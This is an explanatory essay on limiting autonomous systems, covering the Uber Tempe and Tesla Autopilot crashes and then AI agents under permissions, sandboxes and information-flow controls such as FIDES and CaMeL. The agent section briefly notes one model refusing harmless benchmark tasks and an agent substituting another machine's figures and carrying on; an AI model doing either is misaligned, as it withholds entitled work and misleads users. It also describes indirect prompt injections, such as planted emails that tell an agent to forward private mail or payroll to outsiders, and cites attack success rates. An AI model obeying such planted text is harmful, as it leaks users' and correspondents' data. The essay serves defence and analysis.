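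The software predicted where an object would go from its typical goal and its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as new. It gave "other" objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

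| Seconds before impact | Herzberg classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
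| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg walked roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds. She would have moved about five feet each second, enough to show her direction, but the software kept discarding that information. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assigned her the wrong goal. It predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, when she was crossing it.

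At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved further into the lane and the plan no longer worked.

### A pause to suppress false alarms

The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring unusually hard or abrupt braking. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the driver took over. The car did not alert the driver when this delay began.

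Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for no reason. Other drivers had already rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months. The worry was reasonable, but the pause made the car depend on the driver to watch the road.

When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

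The pause was a bad idea, but removing it would not have been enough. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared but could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. Only 1.2 seconds remained, because most of the available time had passed while the software was reclassifying her.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping completely, since slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

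Volvo stood to benefit from that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, tried the same model on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### A traffic rule treated as a fact

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could classify a person away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, and it might predict that they would cross if it tracked them consistently, but it could not assign them the goal of crossing the road. The software also never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

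Uber had in effect designed its software as if pedestrians would obey a traffic rule. Arizona law forbids pedestrians to cross between two intersections with traffic signals except at a marked crosswalk. It also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway. The software reflected this duty less well than the pedestrian's, though the driver's duty would hardly be necessary if everyone obeyed the crossing rule.

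Uber knew that people jaywalk, but the part of its software that assigned goals did not account for jaywalkers. The company trained its test drivers with motorised dummies that acted as jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The road's wide central median also had brick paths that looked meant for walking, despite signs telling people not to cross. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on and made the signs visible from both sides. These changes may keep some people off the road, but a car still has to avoid hitting anyone who crosses.

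Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the NTSB concluded that drugs might have impaired her perception and judgment. She could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away. Her drug use may explain why she crossed when she did, but it does little to excuse the design, because city streets always have some intoxicated people on them. In an earlier study of 15 pedestrian crashes, the agency found that alcohol or other drugs had impaired the pedestrian's decisions in six.

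After the Tempe crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the pause before braking and let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This result is weak evidence that the software was safe in general, because Uber already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

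The company resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms at that speed. This is a good use of restriction, because a slow car can brake for an uncertain detection with less danger to the traffic behind it.

### What happened to the safety driver and Uber

Uber relied on its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to catch the software's mistakes. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react to Herzberg. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening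 to the show and was checking work messages.

The same report blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and supervision. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber originally put two people in each car but switched to one in autumn 2017, partly to run more cars. It filmed the drivers but rarely checked the recordings, although it had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

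Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. It closed its Arizona testing operation in 2018 and transferred its self-driving division to another company, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020.

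Some critics regard Vasquez as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she only partly controlled. That description fits the criminal case better than the accident report, which criticises Uber at length. She had a real chance to prevent the death, but Uber could have expected some drivers to stop paying attention, and it had removed the colleague who might have noticed.

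Uber gained more test miles per employee by using one driver per car, while pedestrians bore much of the added danger. This is closer to moral hazard in the strict sense than anything in Waymo's freeway record. Arizona did not require the company to submit a safety plan before testing. In letters after its investigation, the NTSB (2019) asked the state to require one and have experts review it.

### How streets acquired jaywalkers

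Crossing a street wherever one liked was once normal. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how Americans in the early twentieth century generally saw city streets as public places for walking, selling and playing. When a car killed a child, newspapers and judges tended to blame the driver.

In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring devices that would limit cars to 25 mph in the city. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. Norton argues that the threat of such laws helped unite the car industry behind a different solution, in which pedestrians would take more responsibility for staying out of the way.

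The word "jaywalker" helped by mocking people for not knowing how to behave in a city, since a "jay" was an unsophisticated person from the countryside. Motoring clubs promoted the word, and Boy Scouts handed out cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. Los Angeles adopted strict crossing rules in 1925, which influenced a national model traffic ordinance a few years later.

Cincinnati's petitioners wanted to restrict cars, but the new rules applied to pedestrians. The car industry was only partly responsible for these rules. Kansas City had a crossing rule as early as 1912, and many police officers and safety campaigners supported such rules because cars were killing thousands of people. Crosswalks and signals probably saved lives, but people still crossed elsewhere.

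### Should people adapt to self-driving cars?

A few months after Herzberg's death, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that to make self-driving cars safe, companies should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate, instead of building AI to handle every unusual road user. He was replying to journalists at The Verge, who had raised the problem of people doing unexpected things on the road, such as riding a pogo stick. Ng sat on the board of Drive.ai, a self-driving company, so he had a stake in how the problem was solved.

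Part of Ng's argument is sensible. People have learned not to stand in front of trains, and someone bouncing along a highway is in danger from human drivers too. Drive.ai also did some of the adapting itself by painting its vans bright orange, fitting them with screens that showed messages to pedestrians, and running them in a small part of Frisco, Texas. People can adjust to a machine more easily if they can tell it is coming and what it will do.

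The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that companies had promised cars that would eliminate traffic deaths, and now wanted everyone else to change their behaviour to make that possible. In practice, a public campaign cannot reach every toddler, tourist or drunk person, and the car still has to recognise the people the campaign misses. Trains are a poor comparison because they run on tracks, often behind fences, while people live and shop along ordinary streets.

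Expecting pedestrians to adapt to a car would also burden some more than others. Using the nearest crosswalk in Tempe could have meant a detour of more than 700 feet to reach the point directly across the road, which is a minor nuisance for a healthy adult but a long way for someone who walks with difficulty. Anyone who decides that pedestrians should adapt ought to take such burdens into account.

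Several American states and cities have relaxed their jaywalking laws. In 2021, Kansas City repealed its rule and Virginia barred police from stopping people solely for jaywalking. Since 2023, police in California have been able to stop a jaywalker only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised crossing outside crosswalks and against signals in 2025, though pedestrians there must still yield to traffic with the right of way. A common reason for these changes was that police had disproportionately ticketed Black and Latino people. Under the new rules, a carmaker's software that leaves out jaywalkers may not even match local law.

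### Williston and the limits in the manual

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was using it on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the road. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and the impact tore off its roof and killed the driver. Neither Autopilot nor the emergency braking had detected the truck.

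The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes "hard" constraints, which the car enforced, from "soft" ones, which Tesla only stated:

| Constraint on Autopilot | What happened if the driver ignored it |
|---|---|
| Fasten the seat belt | Autopilot would not start |
| Keep to the system's maximum speed | The car slowed again when the driver released the accelerator |
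| Respond to warnings to hold the wheel | The car eventually stopped in its lane |
| Use automatic steering only on limited-access roads | Nothing |

The road at Williston was not a limited-access road, because side roads joined it directly. A driver might still have thought the manual allowed the steering function there, because one warning said it was for "highways and limited-access roads", and this was a highway. Another passage made it clearer that Tesla meant highways with entry and exit ramps.

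The car's software classed the road at Williston as "preferred" and would have allowed Autopilot to drive at up to 90 mph there. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on an undivided road that the software classed as "non-preferred", where it limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. Tesla was already using road data to limit Autopilot's speed, so it could have used such data to decide whether Autopilot should run at all.

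The hard constraint on attention was also weak. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. A hand on the wheel does not show that the driver is looking at the road. Although the truck driver failed to give way, he and the Tesla driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The NTSB named that failure and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him use it without paying attention.

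### The recommendation and Tesla's reply

In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions they had designed them for. It also asked the regulator, NHTSA, to develop a way to verify that the carmakers had done so. The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. NHTSA can order recalls, but it had closed its own investigation of Autopilot that January without finding a defect.

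In a later letter, the NTSB (2021) reported that NHTSA had no plans to develop such a method and preferred to act if it found a defect. Tesla had replied that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". By the time of the letter, the NTSB had rated Tesla's response unacceptable and the other five companies' responses acceptable.

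Tesla's position has some logic, because a driver who is watching the road can recognise a crossing truck, so a Level 2 system does not have to handle every situation on its own. Carmakers have sold ordinary cruise control for decades without confining it to particular roads. If a system were restricted by road, a map error could also switch it off at an awkward moment.

But this argument depends on the driver paying attention, and Autopilot made it easier to stop doing so. Tesla also did not really leave the choice of road to the driver, since its manual warned against using the system on city streets. SAE's J3016 standard likewise treats the operating domain of a Level 2 system as limited. If Tesla thought the warning important enough to print, it should have had a good reason not to enforce it.

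On 1 March 2019, another Tesla drove under a truck that was crossing a highway, this time in Delray Beach, Florida, and the driver died. Investigators found that he had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. Quicker reminders to hold the wheel could have done little in that time, but a limit on where Autopilot could be used would have stopped it from starting. He might still have crashed, because nobody knows whether he would have watched the road more carefully without it. The NTSB counted NHTSA's failure to act on the 2017 recommendation among the contributing causes.

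In December 2023, after a new NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's controls against misuse. The software update added warnings and extra checks for drivers who used automatic steering outside controlled-access highways, but it did not prevent them from doing so.

### The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

The victims of the third Florida crash were outside the Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had stopped there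 with her.

McGee settled separately with the victims' side, and the case against Tesla went to trial in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. McGee testified that Autopilot had "failed him" (Tesla North, *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict*, 2025).

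On 1 August 2025, the jury found Autopilot defective. Some news reports put the award at $329 million and others at $243 million, because the larger figure includes compensation for McGee's share of the fault. The table takes the total from Law360, McGee's 67% from Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) and Tesla's share from Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

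| | Whole award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 100% | 33% |
| Compensation | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $329 million | about $243 million |

Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The company had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

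After the verdict, the victims' lawyer Brett Schreiber said that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. The jury may have accepted that argument, but it also heard about Tesla's marketing and its methods for keeping drivers attentive, so we cannot tell from the damages how much the lack of a road restriction mattered.

Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award, saying that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Stempel, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*).

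The case then went to a federal appeals court, where it was still pending in July 2026. Several groups filed arguments on Tesla's side that month. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages only if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would make it about $128 million, because three times the full $129 million is more than the jury awarded.

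Business groups raised a broader objection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) opposes a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", and NetChoice, a technology trade association, argues that the award judged a 2019 car by current industry standards. Courts should be careful not to fault a company for omitting a safeguard that nobody had thought of, but limiting a system to suitable roads was a known safeguard. The NTSB had recommended it to Tesla 19 months before the Key Largo crash, and General Motors had already confined its Super Cruise system to mapped highways. The objection still has some basis, because such limits were not yet standard across the industry.

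### Different faults need different remedies

Stricter enforcement of the limits on where the car could drive would not have saved Herzberg, because Uber's software would not start outside the mapped routes and the car was on one of them. The company needed to correct its assumptions about who might be on those routes, for example by comparing the software's design with what its own test drivers were seeing. Until then, it could have driven its cars more slowly or kept two people in each one.

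In the Florida case, Tesla had already identified the roads suitable for Autopilot. Better wording in the manual might have helped a few careful readers, but drivers could ignore it and use Autopilot elsewhere. The remedy was to block Autopilot from starting on unsuitable roads. McGee would then have had to steer, and although he might still have reached for the phone, he would have had a stronger reason to look up.

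A warning in a manual also reaches only the car's owner or driver. Benavides Leon and Angulo had no say in where McGee used Autopilot, and a warning to him could not have alerted them to the danger.

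## Software agents confined by permissions and sandboxes

An AI agent that handles its user's email has to read text that anybody can send. An email may contain an instruction for the agent, such as to forward private correspondence to an outsider. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model behind the agent receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email as one string of text. Markers in the string show where each part came from, but the model has only learned to respect them, and it sometimes treats a stranger's instruction as its user's even when it has read the words correctly.

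### Spotting the planted text

Developers can try to improve recognition by training the model to give a stranger's text less authority than its user's, or by running a filter that removes suspicious instructions before the model reads them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction, with no protection beyond the models' own training. GPT-4.1, from 2025, carried out the attacker's goal in 36.1% of them, the newer Claude Fable 5 in 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

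That is a big improvement, although a low score can also mean that a model isn't very capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite carried out only 2.1% of the attacks, but it also completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may have been bad at following anyone's instructions. Caution can also cause false positives. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, possibly because they looked like a security test.

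Even GPT-5.5, which resisted all 949 attempts, could have a true failure rate of up to 0.4%, and real attackers aren't limited to the benchmark's attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people found attacks that worked against every leading model included. Unlike a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car, someone who plants an instruction is trying to fool the software and can adapt to each new filter.

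### Limiting what the agent can reach

The alternative is to assume that some planted text will get through, and to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine, or sandbox | Damage to files and programs outside it | Damage to whatever the owner put inside |
| List of allowed sites | Contact with any other site | Misuse of the allowed ones |
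| Narrow credentials | Actions that the agent's account has no right to take | Misuse of the rights it does have |
| Rules on data flow | Untrusted text steering a sensitive action | Text that is false or misleading |

An agent can leak private data at a stranger's request only if it has access to the data, reads the stranger's text, and has a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Fixed limits permanently remove one of the three. A coding agent in a sandbox with no internet connection can read a malicious file without leaking anything, but it also can't download a missing software library. Rules on data flow are more selective, because they block an action only if untrusted text influenced it or if private data would reach somebody who isn't allowed to see it.

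### How FIDES handles a meeting request

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that enforces such rules. Suppose a user asks the agent to read the top three emails in the inbox and, if one requests a meeting, to add the meeting to the calendar.

1. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by its source. The user's request is trusted, and the text of the emails is untrusted. Anything that the agent derives from both counts as untrusted.
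2. The planning model, which decides what to do, calls the tool that fetches emails. FIDES stores their text in memory and shows the planner only a placeholder.
3. The planner passes the placeholder to a second, quarantined model, which can read the emails but has no tools. That model must answer yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
4. The planner reads the answer. A stranger's text could make it wrong, but nobody can fit an instruction into a yes or a no.
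5. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model copies the date, time and names into a fixed form, which stays hidden from the planner.
6. The planner asks to create the event from the hidden form. FIDES checks the labels against a policy and then either runs the calendar tool or blocks it.

The strictest policy would block the calendar event even then, because an answer drawn from an untrusted email influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues suggest an exception for answers this short. Under that exception, a stranger could still get a bogus meeting into the calendar, but could not use the same email to make the agent forward the mailbox.

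In 2023, Willison proposed the idea of using two separate models. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea more strictly. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short program before fetching any data. Untrusted text cannot add a step to that program, but it can still affect which prewritten branch the program follows and what data a step uses, such as the wording of a message. CaMeL can therefore also check the data going into each tool against a policy, for example to keep private information from people who aren't allowed to see it.

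Both systems resemble an interlocked robot cell because software outside the model checks each sensitive action before it happens. They treat every untrusted email alike, so they don't have to detect malicious text, but people still have to decide which sources to trust. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data, such as the body of an email, as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company setting up a real agent has no list of the types of data attackers will use, and if it wrongly trusts one source, an instruction planted there could reach the planner.

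### Protection gained and tasks lost

Much of the evidence on these systems comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last row is calculated from the others.

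| | Unprotected agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (40 tasks) | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Messaging (21) | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Travel (20) | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking (16) | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| All 97 | 82% | 41% | 52% |

FIDES's policy checks alone stopped every attack. The placeholders and the quarantined model mainly helped the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked. Even so, its task completion rate was 30 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

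Some of that loss was intentional, because many banking tasks involved reading a file and doing what it said, which is also what an agent does when it obeys a planted instruction. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the placeholders' names. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Newer work has extended these designs to harder settings, such as several agents working together. The label marking text as untrusted can get lost when one agent passes the text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as a request from its user. Keeping instructions and data separate at each handover stopped those attacks too.

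On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, confining each agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Keeping the labels across handovers reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one for the strongest two. Most failures arose because the planner committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent could not find the figures it needed and supplied those for a different machine or period, and the plan continued as if they were correct.

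Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to confine. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click can log a user in or delete data, depending on what is under the pointer. Their planner had to cover whatever might be on the screen, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Somebody who controls part of the screen, such as an advertiser, might still be able to steer it into the wrong branch.

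### An email assistant under three envelopes

Suppose an assistant reads all of an office manager's mail, including messages from strangers. Any of three envelopes could confine it. Under the first, it can write drafts, but only the manager can send them. Under the second, it can send mail itself, but only to colleagues. Under the third, it can write to anyone, provided that no text from an incoming message influenced the decision to send or the choice of recipient. The manager can lift this restriction for a particular message by vouching for it.

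| | Drafts only | Colleagues only | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the manager's boss a summary of today's mail | Manager has to send it | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to a new customer | Manager has to send it | No | Yes, if the manager asked for that reply |
| Send the ten messages that a supplier's email asks for | Manager has to send them | Only those to colleagues | After the manager vouches for the email |
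| Planted instruction to send the payroll to an outsider | At most an unsent draft | Blocked | Blocked |
| Planted instruction to send the payroll to a colleague | At most an unsent draft | Possible | Blocked |
| Planted text that falsifies a summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The drafts-only envelope looks safest, but it depends on the manager reading every draft before sending it. The colleagues-only envelope needs no approvals and would suit someone who rarely writes to outsiders, but would be nearly useless to a salesperson. Labelled data allows the most work and blocks both payroll leaks, but someone has to set up the labels correctly.

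None of the three prevents a false summary. If a message leads the assistant to report falsely that a supplier has changed its bank details, the manager may pay the wrong account. The manager takes the harmful action, so no limit on the assistant's actions can stop it.

### Operational design domains for agents

The manager's customers cannot tell what operating limits the assistant has, or whether anyone has tested them. Several researchers have therefore proposed that companies declare the conditions each AI agent is designed to work in (its operational design domain), as they do for driverless cars.

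*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) is an early proposal of this kind for AI in general. Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model's risks across every possible use, and compared this to aviation, where regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. The proposed categories include the field of use, the people involved, the system's interfaces and the assets at stake. They are a good checklist for finding risks, but they don't define the point at which an agent should stop.

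Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, come closer to that. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. Their draft would describe each agent on four axes, and each axis comes with a way for the claim to fail:

| Axis | What the institution declares | When the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One of five tiers, from suggestions only to acting without approval | Logs show that people approve actions automatically |
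| Domain | The use, data, customers and jurisdiction | The agent carries on after leaving its domain |
| Actions | Which of 12 classes it may and may not take, from reading data to moving money | Its credentials permit a forbidden action |
| Controls | Which of 55 safeguards surround it, such as a sandbox or spending cap | A documented safeguard isn't running |

The institution that deploys the agent makes the declaration, and a named owner signs it. For more assurance, the institution tests the agent or has an independent assessor do so. The declaration expires after a set period, or sooner if a new model, tool or credential changes what the agent might do. The scheme is voluntary so far, and the model risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 doesn't cover AI agents.

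In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a limit on how long an agent may continue before a checkpoint. They also let the agent's operating envelope shrink during a task, so a care robot on its rounds would skip a room that staff had closed for a medical procedure. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) derive an agent's permissions from a job description. Their compliance agent may flag a suspicious payment and file a report on it, but may not approve a loan.

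Limiting an agent's actions is like keeping a robotaxi off freeways, because software can check whether an account has the right to move money just as it can look up the class of a road. Limits on subject matter are much harder to enforce. A customer who writes about a missed payment may be asking about a bill, seeking debt advice or making a complaint, and the agent has to interpret the message to determine whether the request is outside its domain. It needs recognition to detect the boundary, as Waymo's cars did with traffic cones. Unlike the class of a road, the result can also depend on how a stranger words the message.

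A single permission can also cover very different actions. An agent allowed to send email can thank a supplier or accept a contract. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of outputs avoids much of this difficulty. In a Utah pilot, for example, an AI can prescribe only from a short list of acne treatments. But few office jobs consist of choosing from a list.

An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions. Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. Without taking any forbidden action, it missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Their simulated tests caught the fault. In a separate study, however, their best method of generating such tests covered only 48% of the regulatory requirements.

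### Who is inside the envelope

The people inside an agent's envelope are those whose decisions, messages or work it handles. The most obvious is the user, whom many agents must ask for approval before doing anything consequential. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who receive too many of these requests start to approve them without thinking.

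Labelling data can reduce the number of approvals an agent requests. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 19. The first agent completed 24% of the tasks without asking for approval, FIDES completed 50%, and a new planner that takes the policy into account completed 59%.

The new planner can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so an email that lists ten jobs requires one decision instead of ten. But a single mistake then lets through everything in the email, and a planted instruction is easy to miss in a long message. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in simulated runs and assumed that people would reject every malicious action. Their figures therefore measure how often an agent would interrupt the user, but not how carefully the user would answer.

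There is little evidence from real use, and most of it comes from companies that sell agents. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing its coding tool had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. In February 2026 it reported that new users let the tool act without permission prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The difference could be due to fatigue, but experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the tool work.

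Fewer permission requests should allow more care with each one. Somebody who has five minutes a day to review 100 requests can spend three seconds on each. If a sandbox removes 84 of them, that person can spend almost 19 seconds on each of the other 16. This makes people safer only if the sandbox removes the harmless requests and leaves the risky ones.

If the logs show that people approve an agent's requests without thinking, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings. They also suggest occasionally inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, to see whether reviewers catch them. This is a good test of whether the oversight is real, but a company could also use the results to blame its reviewers. Khlaaf notes that critics see the "human in the loop" as a way to shift accountability. An employee who has three seconds to review each request is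 in much the same position as Uber's safety driver in Tempe. The accountable person should be someone who can narrow the agent's permissions or hire more reviewers.

People who write to an agent's user never agreed to deal with the agent. FIDES can protect them by labelling each message with its permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, then only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both. The policies make an exception if the user requested the message and no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. They therefore protect Ana from a stranger's planted instruction, but not from a user who carelessly asks the agent to send her information to someone else.

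*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) discusses one design that relies on website owners to mark the parts of a page that an agent should not trust. The owner of a large forum might do this, but the owner of a neglected site has little reason to. Its designers found that language models could not reliably add the labels instead. The paper proposes hiding the whole screen by default and revealing only what fixed rules identify as trusted, which requires no work from website owners but also hides much harmless content.

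When agents from different organisations deal with one another, no single company controls the whole operating environment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the necessary controls are then beyond the deploying company's reach. For example, a firm usually can't inspect its supplier's agent.

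### Does confinement weaken the incentive to improve the model?

Confinement may weaken the incentive to improve a model's ability to recognize attacks. Without confinement, GPT-4.1 carried out more than a third of the attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried, while GPT-5.5 carried out none. When the system confined the models by keeping labels across every handover, neither carried out any. On this benchmark, a company using such a system would see no security benefit in paying for the better model. The planner also never reads the planted text, so its record contains no evidence of whether it would have obeyed.

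That ignorance is easier to correct than it was in a free-fire zone, because a company can log the actions its policy blocks and can test the same model without protection, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did. Confinement also does not prevent false summaries, which gives the company another reason to improve recognition.

It is not known whether companies that confine their agents invest less in recognition. The closest evidence is that stronger models fail fewer additional tasks when confined, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep improving their models. But this encourages developers to improve how well models plan without seeing the data, which is a different skill from recognizing planted instructions.

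Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the agent's vendor, would have been responsible for the missed sanctions matches. The bank therefore has good reason to set permissions carefully, but the vendor has less reason to improve its model unless the contract or the risk of losing customers gives it one. Moral hazard in the strict sense is more likely where an assistant could leak a correspondent's private message, because the user may lose very little from the leak.

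The best argument for confinement is that it limits harm while developers work on improving their models. Companies are already using agents, and an attacker can rewrite a message much faster than a developer can retrain a model. The drawbacks of confinement have also been shrinking as models improve. An owner can start by letting the agent write only drafts, then let it write to colleagues once tests and logs support the change.

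The main threat to this plan is user impatience. A user whose agent keeps failing at ordinary tasks will be tempted to grant it every permission at once, whether or not its recognition has improved. A company can guard against this by giving each new permission an expiry date and requiring new tests to renew it.

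## An AI prescriber limited to a short list of drugs

Limits on an AI agent's actions are easiest to enforce when the agent can only choose from a fixed list. In Utah, a system from the start-up Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes for it, but only from a short list of creams and gels. Unlike a buffer zone or a fence, which restricts who is in a place, the list restricts the consequences of a mistake. The system may misjudge a patient's skin, but it cannot prescribe a dangerous drug as a result.

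The pilot began on 5 October 2026. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division can agree to waive a rule for one company for up to a year, with possible extensions. Utah cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

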